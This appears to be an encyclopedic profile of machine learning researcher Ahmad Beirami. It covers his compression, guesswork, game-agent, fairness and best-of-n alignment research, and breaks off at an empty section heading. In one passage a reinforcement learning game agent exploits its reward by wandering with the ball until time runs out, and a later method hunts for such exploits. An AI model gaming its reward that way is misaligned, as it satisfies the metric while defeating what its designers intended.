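# Ahmad Beirami: from information theory to language model alignment

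## Career and early research in information theory

Ahmad Beirami is a machine learning researcher who trained in information theory, the mathematical study of how far data can be compressed and how reliably it can be transmitted. He has worked on compressing network traffic, the difficulty of guessing passwords, game-playing agents, fairness in trained models and, more recently, aligning language models, which means adjusting them after their initial training so that their answers fit what people want. Across these varied topics, much of the mathematics concerns moving from one probability distribution to another and working out what is lost in the process.

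### Career

Beirami won a bronze medal in the Iranian Mathematics Olympiad in 2002. By 2009 he was at Georgia Tech, where he earned his doctorate in electrical and computer engineering under Faramarz Fekri. His committee approved his dissertation, *Network Compression via Network Memory* (2014), on 31 March 2014, and he graduated that May. In March 2015, Georgia Tech (2015) announced that he had won a best-thesis award from Sigma Xi, a scientific honour society. One online bibliography, *Ahmad Beirami*, lists the thesis under the year of the award instead of 2014.

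By then he was a postdoctoral associate and adjunct assistant professor at Duke University. He went on to a joint postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard and MIT. In 2018 he left academia for the games company Electronic Arts, where he led research on agents that test video games. He then moved to Meta to work on digital assistants, probably in 2020, when he began publishing on dialogue systems. He joined Google in about 2022 and worked on its Gemini models.

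Beirami left Google DeepMind in 2025 after "three incredible years", as he wrote on the social network Bluesky (Beirami, 2025). An out-of-date Google Research staff profile, *Ahmad Beirami*, still lists him as a research scientist there. His Bluesky profile, with posts up to 5 November 2025, described his current work only as "stealth", which usually means a company that has not yet announced itself. His own website lists no employer after Google.

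His other honours came after he left academia. He and his co-authors won an outstanding paper award from the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society in 2022 for their work on game agents, and another from the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025 for a paper on safety training. He also remained involved in his original field as an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* from 2022 to 2024.

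### What a wrong code costs

A lossless compressor gives short codewords to likely data and long codewords to unlikely data. The ideal length for an item of probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so an item with a one-in-eight chance gets three bits. The average of these lengths over everything a source might produce is the source's entropy. If a decoder must be able to separate consecutive codewords, no code has a shorter average length.

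Suppose now that an engineer has the probabilities wrong, and builds the code for a distribution Q when the data really follow P. The average codeword gets longer, and the increase is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The answer is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

A source that emits three letters with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has an entropy of 1.485 bits per letter. A code that treats the letters as equally likely needs log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits per letter. The difference, about 0.099 bits, is the KL divergence between the two distributions. Swapping the distributions gives 0.101, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, but it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Researchers who align language models use the same formula to measure how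 far a model has moved from its starting point.

### Universal compression and short packets

In practice, the statistics of the data are not known in advance. Universal compression is lossless compression that works without them, and its redundancy is the number of bits beyond the entropy that it needs as a result.

How many bits should that be? Suppose that d unknown numbers describe the source. One natural scheme is a two-part code: the first part describes an estimate of those numbers, and the second part encodes the data with the code that suits the estimate. A finer estimate makes the first part longer and the second part shorter. The trick is to see where extra precision stops helping. A sequence of n symbols pins down each parameter only to within about 1/√n. An error of that size is harmless, because KL divergence grows with the square of the error, so over n symbols the loss stays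 roughly constant. That leaves about √n values worth telling apart for each parameter. Naming one of them takes log₂ √n bits, which is half of log₂ n, and naming all d takes

(d/2) log₂ n bits.

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen had already proved that this is the right leading term for nearly all sources as n grows without limit. The overhead hardly matters for a long file, since (d/2) log n divided by n goes to zero. But network packets are short, with a usual Ethernet limit of 1,500 bytes. If the bytes are independent, with 256 possible values, there are 255 unknown probabilities (the last follows from the others), and the leading term is 127.5 × log₂ 1,500, or about 1,345 bits. Describing the source therefore takes about 168 bytes, or 11% of the packet.

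This number is too high, though, because the lower-order terms are large at such a length. The fuller formula gives the minimax redundancy, meaning the redundancy of the best code on the source that is worst for it:

R̄ = (d/2) log₂ (n / 2πe) + log₂ ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ

Here I(θ) is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much information each symbol provides about the parameters θ. For the packet above, the 2πe reduces the estimate by 522 bits and the integral by another 498. That leaves about 325 bits, or 41 bytes, a quarter of the first estimate. One formula in the dissertation omits the e, which would give 509 bits, but the version with the e matches the classical theorem of Clarke and Barron. The 325-bit figure is still rough, because the formula is an approximation for long sequences and this packet has only six symbols per parameter.

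A minimax figure concerns the worst source, so it leaves open whether a typical source is any cheaper. Beirami and Fekri (2011), in *Results on the Redundancy of Universal Compression for Finite-Length Sequences*, took up that question for finite n, and the dissertation has the later form of their answer. Draw the source's parameters at random from Jeffreys' prior, the distribution of parameters that is hardest on the compressor. Then the probability that the redundancy is at most (1 − ε)R̄ is no greater than

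2^(−εR̄) × f(n),

where f(n) is always below e and tends to 1. Put in 325 bits and ε = 0.1, and fewer than one source in two billion gets away with less than 90% of the minimax redundancy. With many parameters, then, practically every source costs nearly as much as the worst one. With only one or two parameters the exponent is small, the bound is weak, and many sources compress noticeably better than the minimax figure suggests.

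As theory, this result refines a bound by Neri Merhav and Meir Feder, which has the same form but uses the constant e in place of f(n). Beirami proved the sharper bound for two-part codes, including a normalised kind that reaches the minimax redundancy. He also argued that some codes attain the bound, and conjectured that it holds for every code that satisfies the standard decodability condition. The calculations that follow from the bound are probably more useful. If each byte's probabilities depend on the byte before, there are 256 × 255 = 65,280 parameters. Beirami calculated that at least 95% of such sources with an entropy of 1 bit per byte incur an overhead of 38% or more at a length of 256 kB. That threshold falls to 16% at 1 MB and 0.5% at 64 MB.

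He also compressed a week of traffic from CNN's web server with two standard universal algorithms. Pieces of 1 kB compressed to about 5 bits per byte and 16 MB to about 0.5, so most of the information that would help compress a packet is in other packets. Some of this tenfold gap likely comes from repetition between pages, which a compressor can exploit only when it has many pages, rather than from the extra bits needed to estimate parameters.

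### Memory of earlier traffic

The dissertation's solution is to let routers keep those other packets. Beirami credits Fekri with the basic idea, fellow student Mohsen Sardari with daily discussions that set much of the direction, and Georgia Tech professor Raghupathy Sivakumar with the practical motivation.

In an example network, a server sends pages to a series of clients through a router. Traffic for earlier clients has already passed through the router, so the server and router share a record of m symbols from the same source. When a new client requests a page, the server uses that record to compress it, and the router uses its own copy to decompress it. The router then compresses the page again in the ordinary way before sending it to the client, because the new client has no such record. All the saving is therefore on the path between the server and the router.

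The redundancy on that path follows from the earlier formula. Learning the source from m + n symbols costs about (d/2) log (m + n), and the traffic already sent has covered (d/2) log m of it. The difference is

(d/2) log₂ (1 + n/m).

For a 1,500-byte packet from a source with 255 parameters, and with 4 MB of memory, not knowing the source adds less than a tenth of a bit to the compressed length, which is therefore very close to the entropy.

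The amount of memory needed depends on how complicated the source is. For the 65,280-parameter source with an entropy of half a bit per byte, Beirami calculated that 8.9 MB gives 99% of the gain from unlimited memory. A later journal paper, *Packet-Level Network Compression* (Beirami et al., 2015), reported that only 4 MB was needed to approach the entropy limit. Memory is less useful when each transfer contains more data. With the same source, 8 MB of memory guarantees an improvement by a factor of 2.32 for a 32 kB sequence, but for a 32 MB sequence even unlimited memory guarantees an improvement of only about 1%.

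Experiments on real traffic confirmed much of this. *Memory-Assisted Universal Compression of Network Flows* (Sardari, Beirami and Fekri, 2012), presented at INFOCOM, a leading networking conference, adapted two existing algorithms. Context tree weighting estimates the probability of each bit from the bits before it. LZ77, the method behind the zip format, replaces repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies. On the CNN traffic, context tree weighting compressed 100 bytes to about 87 on its own and to 31 with 4 MB of memory. For packets of about 1 kB, memory improved compression by a factor of about 2.5. Context tree weighting did better than LZ77, as one would expect if much of the shared structure is statistical rather than exact repeats.

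Sardari and colleagues then simulated what this would do for a whole network in which only a few routers have memory. They used random networks of 2,000 and 4,000 nodes with an Internet-like structure, where a small core of highly connected nodes carries most of the traffic. Fewer than 2% of nodes lay on more than 90% of the shortest paths. Adding memory to 2.5% of the nodes was enough to halve total traffic, measured as bits times the number of links they cross.

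The simulation that showed the halving assumed a gain of 3 on each compressed path, somewhat above the 2.5 from the traces. The halving also required new routing, because a longer route through a memory node can produce less total traffic than the shortest route. With ordinary shortest-path routing and a gain of g per path, the network-wide gain cannot exceed 2g/(g + 1), which is 1.5 when g is 3.

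Assuming a single source was a more serious simplification, because a real web server sends out many kinds of content, and statistics from one kind are a poor guide to another. Sardari, Beirami and colleagues (2013), joined by Jun Zou, addressed this in *Content-aware network data compression using joint memorization and clustering*, presented at INFOCOM. They sorted the stored packets into a hierarchy of clusters so that similar packets could be used to compress each new one. They reported a twofold improvement over ordinary end-to-end compression on real traces.

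The theory has remained more useful than the application, because encryption has since become the norm on the web. Encrypted data look random to anyone without the key, so an intermediate router can neither model the payload nor compress it. Beirami had listed encrypted traffic among the dissertation's open problems. The formula for redundancy with memory, however, doesn't depend on routers and applies wherever two parties already share data from the same source.

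### Guesswork

The dissertation's last technical chapter leads to a different problem, which is how to code data sent in packets. Ordinary codes must let the decoder tell where one codeword ends and the next begins. A packet's header already marks where the packet ends, so a code for packets only needs to give different data different codewords. The best such code ranks all possible strings from most to least likely and assigns the shortest codewords first. The length of a string's codeword is then within one bit of the logarithm of the string's rank.

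A string's guesswork is its place in a list of possible strings ordered from most to least likely. It is also the number of tries an attacker needs to find a secret string by guessing in that order, when a system reveals only whether each guess is right. Guesswork also arises in decoding messages sent over noisy channels, the problem for which researchers first studied it.

Beirami worked on guesswork at Duke and MIT with Robert Calderbank, Mark Christiansen, Ken Duffy and Muriel Médard. Their main result is in *A Characterization of Guesswork on Swiftly Tilting Curves* (Beirami, Calderbank and colleagues, 2018), which appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* in 2019. The paper studies strings whose letters are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and its main tool is exponential tilting.

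Exponential tilting reweights a distribution: multiply each probability by an exponential of some score, then rescale so that the total is one. In this paper the score is a multiple of the string's own log-probability, so tilting amounts to raising every probability μ(x) to a power α:

T(μ, α)(x) = μ(x)^α / Σ μ(y)^α

In the three-letter source from before, the letters a, b and c have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 1 these stay the same. At α = 2 they become about 0.11, 0.24 and 0.66, so the most likely letter becomes more likely. At α = ½ they become about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42, which is closer to equal, and at α = 0 they are equal. A negative α reverses the order, so the least likely letter becomes the most likely. As α increases from 0, the distribution moves along a curve from equal probabilities towards certainty about the most likely letter. This is the curve in the paper's title,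 and the paper calls the set of distributions on it a tilted family.

The central theorem is that two sources put all strings of all lengths in the same guessing order if and only if they belong to the same tilted family. Sources in the same family share an order because raising probabilities to a positive power never changes which of two is larger. The converse is more surprising, and it holds because comparisons between longer strings narrow down the probabilities until only the power α is undetermined. For example, the source above and one with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 both rank single letters c, b, a, but they order two-letter strings differently. The string "bb" is less likely than "ac" under the first source (0.09 versus 0.10) but more likely under the second (0.16 versus 0.05).

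An attacker therefore needs to know the source only up to a tilt. A guesser who has the right tilted family but badly misjudges how predictable a set of passwords is will still do as well as one who knows the source exactly. Guessing also involves learning one fewer unknown than compression does, which matters because the number of unknowns determines the penalty for not knowing the source in advance.

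Tilting can also be used to estimate the probability of an unusually long or short search. For each α, a group of strings looks like typical output of the tilted source. Beirami and colleagues proved that the entropy of the tilted source determines the size of this group, and that the real source produces a string in it with probability roughly e^(−D), where D is the KL divergence of the tilted source from the real one. For strings of 1,000 letters from the example source, a typical search takes around 2^1485 guesses, while strings typical of the α = ½ tilt take around 2^1560. The divergence is 0.0173 nats per letter, or 17.3 nats in all, so a search that long has a probability of about three in a hundred million, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than exponentially.

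Beirami and his co-authors acknowledge that some of this was not new. Christiansen and Duffy had earlier established how the probabilities of long searches decay, for a wider class of sources. Their method relied on a convexity property that fails for reverse guesswork, where the list runs from least to most likely. Reverse guesswork gives better estimates for the far end of the usual list, where the searches are longest. Combining the two orders produces an approximation to the whole distribution of guesswork that works even for short strings.

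The assumption of independent letters is a real limitation for judging password security, because people choose words, names and dates, in which each letter depends heavily on its neighbours. The authors thought their treatment could extend to a class of sources with such dependence, but they proved the theorem about tilted families only for independent letters.

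## Game-playing agents, digital assistants, and fair and robust training

When Beirami joined Electronic Arts (EA), the most famous game-playing programs were those that could beat human champions. EA instead wanted agents that could take over some of its playtesting, in which people play an unfinished game so that designers can find faults and see whether it is too hard or badly balanced. Playtests are slow and expensive, and every change to the game can require another round.

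### Agents that play like people

An agent that simply wins is a poor substitute for a human tester. It may react faster than any person or rely on information that players never see, so its success is weak evidence that a player could complete the same level. In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues (2019) therefore distinguished skill, meaning how efficiently an agent completes its task, from style, or how it engages with the game. They admitted that their definition of style was vague, and mostly relied on designers to judge it. Beirami was one of four authors who contributed equally. The paper won the 2022 award, according to IEEE Transactions on Games' *Paper Awards and Recognition*.

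One of the paper's four case studies concerned an unreleased mobile game in which players gather resources and spend them on upgrades. The designers wanted to know how a competent player would progress through the opening. The game's physics was too complicated for an agent to plan ahead, so the team used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from rewards which ones work.

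The team set a goal that an expert player reaches in about five minutes, and let the agent act once a second. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for a valid action, −1 for an invalid one (such as an upgrade it could not afford) and −0.1 for doing nothing. Sometimes doing nothing is the only valid choice, and ten seconds of it cancel out the reward for reaching the goal. The team estimated that a competent person would score around zero at best.

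They then compared agents that could observe the complete state of the game, including a list of the available actions, with agents limited to what a player could see on screen or remember, such as the price of an upgrade they had already looked up. The agents with the player's view took longer to train and ended up playing worse. Some got stuck repeating an invalid action and collecting penalties, because the action left the game almost unchanged and the agent nearly always made the same choice in the same situation.

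This made the team wonder whether people would also struggle to tell which actions were available. After seeking more feedback from human players, the designers concluded that the game needed better visual cues. An agent with the full list of valid actions would probably not have exposed the problem. However, the agent's endless repetition was unlike human play, and the team needed real players to confirm the problem. Training was also slow, taking several hours for five minutes of play on a game server that could not run faster than normal speed.

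Planning takes much less computing time when a game's rules are simple enough to copy. In *Exploring Gameplay With AI Agents* (2018), an earlier EA study without Beirami, de Mesentier Silva, Borovikov and colleagues rebuilt part of The Sims Mobile as a separate program that carried out actions about a thousand times faster. Their agent used A*, an algorithm that searches for the shortest route to a goal. Over 1,000 runs, the second stage of a romance took 13 actions on average, while stages of friendship and rivalry took three or four. The designers found that this romance stage required about twice as much experience as its counterparts, and changed it.

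For an open-world shooter, where style mattered more, Zhao and colleagues built an agent that imitated people, starting from only about five minutes of human demonstrations. A simple agent copied the demonstrations and played on to generate more examples, and the team trained a neural network on the resulting data using a single ordinary processor. OpenAI's Dota 2 bot used 60,000 processor cores and about 300 years of play per day, although its purpose was to win.

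Beirami describes his work at EA as the company's first playtesting driven by reinforcement learning, and says it sped up the discovery of bugs. The published case studies mostly cover balance and design, and don't measure any speedup in finding bugs.

Reinforcement learning also finds ways of playing that nobody intended. In a simulated team sport, one agent learned to wander around its own half with the ball until time ran out, because the opponents were programmed not to chase it there. EA now looks for such behaviour deliberately. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained agents to beat the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Ordinary reinforcement learning kept finding the same two kinds of shot across 20 separate runs. The new method records each successful strategy and stops rewarding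 anything similar, so the next agent has to find something else. Ten rounds took 14 hours on one PC.

When the team first tried the method, six of its strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The agents had the same controls as a player and could act only every fifth frame, so that a person could repeat whatever they discovered. People still do much of the testing. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites studies from 2021 and 2023 on the continuing role of manual tests.

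### Digital assistants at Meta

Beirami writes that at Meta he led an effort across several teams to "invent and prototype" CAIRaoke, which he calls the company's first tool-using digital assistant. Meta AI's *Project CAIRaoke* (2022) names 34 team members, including Beirami, but does not indicate who led the effort.

Digital assistants at the time usually used four separate components to work out what the user meant, keep track of the request, choose the next action and word the reply. A small error in one component could spread to the others, and changing one could mean retraining everything after it. CAIRaoke was a single neural network trained to do all four tasks.

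Meta first used it for reminders on Portal, its video-calling device. If someone asked for a reminder at 6:30, the assistant could ask whether that meant morning or evening, and the person could answer and name the reminder in the same sentence. Meta AI reported a significantly higher success rate than its existing system, in about the same number of turns, but gave no figures. The network could also generate replies, but to avoid offensive ones, Meta used the network only to choose actions and had an older, tightly constrained system word the replies.

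Another worry was that the model might alter names. Asked for a reminder to call Ankita, it might set one to call Ankit, because Ankita is the less common name. *Know Thy Strengths* (Cho, Sankar and colleagues, 2021), a study that Beirami worked on at Meta, measured this kind of failure in dialogue state tracking, the component that records what the user has asked for. Its toolkit, CheckDST, changes test conversations in one way at a time, by rewording a request, adding hesitations and corrections such as "uh" and "no I meant", or scrambling the letters of a name to make one that the model has never seen. A model gets credit only if it is right on both the original and the altered version.

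Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. TripPy, a model that mostly copies words from the conversation, was right on 62.3% of the original turns, and BART-DST, which generates its answer word by word, was right on 52.5%. But BART-DST was right both before and after rewording on 43.0% of turns, compared with 36.2% for TripPy. With hesitations, the figures were 36.5% and 27.7%. TripPy did better only with unfamiliar names, by 16.5% to 9.8%. In those conversations, about a quarter of the names BART-DST produced appeared nowhere in the dialogue, an error that TripPy's copying ruled out. Scrambled names like "mbadgceir" are a harsh test because they don't look like names, whereas real unfamiliar names do.

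### Tilted losses

An average can hide failures in training as well as in testing. A model normally learns by minimising its average loss, where the loss measures how wrong it is on each example. A few bad labels can then distort the model, and a small group can do badly without affecting the average much. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, proposed a single adjustment for both problems. Tian Li and Virginia Smith were at Carnegie Mellon University, and Beirami and Maziar Sanjabi at Facebook, now Meta. They replaced the average with

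(1/t) log [ average of exp(t × loss) ],

where t is a number that the user chooses, called the tilt. As t approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss, and as t becomes very negative, it approaches the smallest.

Four examples with losses 1, 1, 1 and 5 have a mean loss of 2. Their tilted loss is about 3.67 with t = 1 and about 1.28 with t = −1. Ordinary training gives each example a quarter of the influence on the next update. With t = 1, the example with loss 5 gets 95% of the influence, and with t = −1 it gets 0.6%. This method applies the exponential tilting from Beirami's guesswork research to training examples, using their losses as the scores.

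Negative t is therefore useful when the largest losses come from bad data. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting the biological activity of chemical compounds after replacing some of the training values with random numbers. The table gives the typical error on clean test data (root mean square error, so lower is better). Consistent robust regression is a specialised method for bad labels, and the last row shows an ideal case where the bad examples are known and left out.

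| Training method | 20% bad values | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average loss | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.74 |
| Consistent robust regression | 1.10 | 1.51 | 4.07 |
| Tilted loss, t = −2 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.68 |
| Bad examples left out | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

With 40% bad values, the tilted loss did almost as well as the ideal. It still worked at 80% because the bad values were random and had no pattern to learn. When the team gave the bad values a structure in a synthetic test, the model could fit them instead of the real data. The team did not test deliberate attacks. For this task, the method is the same as one from 2013, so only the general framework is new.

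With positive t, the same formula can even out results between groups. The fairness experiment used principal component analysis, which summarises many variables as a few combinations of them. A summary that suits most people may lose more information about a minority. Using a dataset on credit default, the team compared people with high and low education, and calculated how much more information each group lost under a shared summary than under the best summary for that group alone. They then tilted these two losses. With t = 200 the losses became almost equal, matching the result of an earlier method that minimises the larger loss. With t = 10 the gap narrowed less, but the loss also rose less for the group that had been doing better.

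The formula treats a large loss the same way whether it comes from a bad label or a neglected group, so the user has to decide which it is. If the data has both problems, tilting can be applied at two levels. Li and colleagues took data in which one class was 20 times rarer than the other and shuffled 30% of the labels. They used t = −2 within each class to reduce the weight of suspect examples, and t = 50 between classes to increase the weight of the worse-performing class. Accuracy on the rare class was 78%, compared with 24% for ordinary training and 57% for the best competing method.

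*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021), the longer version, reports a modest increase in computation, with training taking two to three times as long as usual. Very large positive values of t make the optimisation harder because the slope of the tilted loss changes more abruptly. Negative values can create several low points where training may settle. The main theorems apply to models such as linear and logistic regression, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

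The first paper also left open how well a tilted model does on new data. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, answered this for negative t, in work with Li and Beirami that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They bounded the gap between the tilted loss on n training examples and the average loss on new data. The bound shrinks like

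n^(−ε/(1+ε)),

where ε is between 0 and 1 and depends on how extreme the losses can be. The only requirement is that the average of loss^(1+ε) is finite, so there need not be any largest possible loss. If ε is 1, four times as much data halves the bound. If ε is ½, that takes eight times as much.

This rate requires t to approach zero as the amount of data grows, because a fixed negative t keeps underestimating the true average. The guarantee therefore applies to values of t near zero, and is less informative about the fixed t = −2 used in the earlier experiments. Aminian and colleagues also bounded the harm from outliers in the training data. In some simple regression problems, they used their bounds to choose t from the data, whereas users previously had to choose it by trial or habit.

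### Penalising dependence on a protected attribute

Tilting evens out losses, but a lender with similar error rates for two groups may still approve one far more often. Demographic parity, a common definition of fairness, requires predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Equalized odds requires independence only among people with the same true outcome, which makes more sense when outcomes differ between groups. Training a model to meet either definition requires a measure of dependence that training can reduce.

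Ordinary correlation can be zero even when two variables are dependent. Suppose a lender approves all middle-aged applicants and nobody younger or older, and the young and old groups are the same size. If the three age groups are coded −1, 0 and 1, the correlation between age and approval is zero, although age fully determines approval. *Rényi Fair Inference* (Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues, 2019) instead used Rényi correlation, which is the highest correlation obtainable by applying any transformation to each variable. Rényi correlation is zero only when the variables are independent. In the lending example it is 1, because squaring the age code gives a perfect correlation with approval.

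The training objective is the prediction loss plus λ times the squared Rényi correlation, where a larger λ puts more weight on fairness. Training alternates between finding the transformations that best reveal the protected attribute in the predictions and changing the model so that its predictions reveal less. For attributes with a few categories, the first step is a standard matrix calculation with an exact answer, whereas earlier methods often trained a second neural network to do it. The calculation uses the whole training set at every update, which is a drawback for large models because they have to train on small random batches.

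FERMI, the method of Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, removed this obstacle. Beirami worked on it at Meta. Its penalty is

Σ p(prediction, group)² / [p(prediction) × p(group)] − 1,

where the sum runs over every combination of prediction and group. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 40% of another of equal size, the penalty is 0.04. With equal approval rates it is zero, and if the lender approves all of one group and none of the other, it is 1. The penalty is never smaller than the squared Rényi correlation, so reducing it limits that as well.

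The formula divides one average by others, and with small batches this ratio is systematically off because each average comes from only a few people. Lowy and colleagues rewrote the penalty as the maximum of an expression that is a plain average over individuals, so any random batch gives an unbiased estimate of the direction in which to adjust the model. They proved that training converges with batches of any size, even a single example. In their experiments, FERMI gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness in every setting, with the largest advantage for small batches and many groups.

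Others have since built on the penalty. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022) combined it with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person. In *f-FERM* (2023), two of FERMI's authors, Baharlouei and Meisam Razaviyayn, worked with another colleague to extend the approach to a family of similar penalties and make it more robust when the data change after training. They left open which penalty in the family is best.

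### Correcting a model after training

All these methods require control over training, which a company using someone else's model may not have. Corrections after training already existed, but they usually applied a different rule to each group, so the user had to know the race or sex of everyone the model assessed. *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2023), a Google project that appeared at ICML in 2024, avoids both problems. Alexandru Ţifrea did the work as an intern, and Beirami was a co-author.

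FRAPPÉ leaves the original model alone and adds a small correction to its score:

fair score = original score + correction.

The correction is a simple model, often a linear one, that uses the same information about a person as the original model. Its training objective adds λ times a fairness penalty to a measure of how far the corrected predictions move from the original ones. Almost any penalty designed for use during training will work. Group membership is needed to calculate the penalty, but not to assess a new person with the finished system.

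For linear and logistic regression, Ţifrea and colleagues proved that this gives the same solution as adding the penalty to the original training. The solutions match because, for these models, a suitable measure of distance from the best fit exactly equals the resulting loss of accuracy on the data. The proof does not cover neural networks, but the correction achieved much the same trade-off between fairness and accuracy in experiments with them.

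FRAPPÉ was also much faster. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, tracing the trade-off with a method called MinDiff took 85.4 minutes in the usual way and 11.7 minutes with FRAPPÉ, including the time to train the original model. Compared with the strongest earlier method for correcting models after training, FRAPPÉ reduced violations of equalized odds by 32% to 53% on four datasets, while increasing prediction error by at most 2%.

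The separation helps most when few people have disclosed their group. A model that learns prediction and fairness together can overfit the few examples with group labels, and measures to prevent this can hurt its predictions. With FRAPPÉ, the original model has already learned from all the data, and only the small correction depends on the scarce labels. In a test on the Adult dataset, both approaches reached similar fairness, but only FRAPPÉ kept its accuracy. This was a proof of concept on one dataset. Because Adult has well-known flaws as a test of fairness, the team also ran its main comparisons on two newer datasets.

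Although the correction doesn't require knowing someone's sex, on the Adult dataset it was correlated with sex, as one would expect from its purpose, and also with marital status among people of the same sex. Ţifrea and his co-authors took no position on which definition of fairness is right for a given decision, and they cautioned that meeting one does not always have the intended social effect.

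## Best-of-n sampling and other methods of aligning language models

FRAPPÉ makes a model fairer while keeping its predictions close to the originals. Much of Beirami's work at Google dealt with a similar trade-off in language models, between producing responses that people prefer and preserving what the model already does well.

Alignment starts from a reference model, which is the language model before this stage of training. Developers also need a reward model, which gives each response a score. They usually train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which one people preferred. They then look for a new model that maximises

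expected reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model,

where β sets the price of each nat of divergence. A small divergence suggests that the new model has kept most of the abilities that the reward model doesn't measure.

This problem has an exact solution. As in Beirami's guesswork research, it is an exponential tilt, but the score is now the reward divided by β:

aligned probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

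Here Z is the rescaling factor. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a good response with reward 1 or a bad one with reward 0. The aligned model then gives the good response 73% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.25.

Calculating Z for a real language model would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible. Reinforcement learning approximates the solution by adjusting the model's weights over many rounds of training. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the weights.

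### How far best-of-n moves the model

Researchers compare alignment methods by plotting the reward or the win rate against KL divergence. The win rate is how often the aligned model's response scores higher than the reference model's response to the same prompt, with ties counting as half. For best-of-n, many papers took the KL divergence to be exactly

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation replaces each response's reward with u, the share of the reference model's responses with a lower reward. If there are no ties, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The largest of n such numbers has density n × u^(n−1), and putting that into the definition of KL divergence gives the formula.

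However, real models can produce the same response twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, first posted in 2024, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With n = 8, best-of-n returns the worse output only if all eight draws produce it, a 1 in 256 chance. The true KL divergence is then 0.67 nats, while the formula gives 1.20. As n grows, the true value never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, but the formula increases without limit.

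The formula is nearly right when the n draws are unlikely to include a repeat. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 8 and responses no likelier than one in a million, that is about 0.0001 nats, so the formula is accurate for long, open-ended answers. It fails when one high-scoring response is likely enough to appear many times among the draws. In hand-picked tests on Google's Gemma 9B model, the formula gave too high a value at around n = 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" Published comparisons that relied on the formula overstated how far best-of-n had moved from the reference model, which made best-of-n look worse than it was.

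Beirami and his co-authors also proposed a better estimate of the divergence, which uses the probability ε that the reference model gave to the selected response. The estimate is close to the old formula when nε is small and levels off near log(1/ε) when nε is large, since further draws mostly repeat earlier responses. In the two-output example it gives 0.672 nats, against a true value of 0.668. They proved that it never exceeds the old formula. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that on average it never falls below the true divergence, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests agreed with the conjecture. The estimate can vary a lot between runs when a rare, high-scoring response appears in only some of them.

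The win rate against the reference model has a simpler bound, n/(n + 1). Best-of-n uses n draws and the reference model uses one more. Without ties, that extra draw has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring highest, so best-of-n wins the remaining n/(n + 1) of the time. Ties lower the win rate. Best-of-4 therefore wins at most 80% of the time, with a KL divergence from the reference model of no more than 0.64 nats.

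An alternative is to keep drawing until a response passes a fixed threshold. In the case without ties, a threshold that 40% of responses pass also gives an 80% win rate and takes 2.5 draws on average, but the divergence is higher, at 0.92 nats. Best-of-n thus stays closer to the reference model but uses more computing. The paper leaves open how best to balance divergence against computing.

### Why such a simple method works so well

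In several experiments, best-of-n had achieved more reward than reinforcement learning for the same KL divergence, even though reinforcement learning is designed to optimise that trade-off. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, including Beirami, looked for an explanation in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024). They first showed that any model that performs nearly as well as the optimal tilted model must be close to it. If a model stays within the same KL budget and its expected reward is at most ε lower, its KL divergence from the optimal model is at most ε/β.

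They then proved that best-of-n meets this condition in a simplified setting, where the model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) independently and the total reward is the sum of the tokens' rewards. For a response of m tokens and a budget of δ nats per token, they set n = e^(mδ). As m grows, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the optimal model goes to zero.

The theorem concerns only the divergence per token, so the total divergence can keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the response's length. The required n is also very large for long responses. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response needs about 22,000 draws.

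Results for small cases are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues reused the three-letter source from the guesswork research. With ten-letter sequences and n of about 3, the average letter frequencies under best-of-n were very close to the optimum. For randomly generated models with more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimal method stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000.

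Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, have since removed the assumption of independent tokens. Their proof covers Markov models, in which each step depends on a fixed amount of preceding context, and rewards that add up over neighbouring steps. A reward for the quality of a whole argument would not usually be such a sum. They also found that, for a single output with no ties, the two methods match exactly only when the reward is a constant plus a multiple of log u, where u is again the share of responses beaten. The tilt then multiplies probabilities by a power of u, as best-of-n does.

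### When the reward model is wrong

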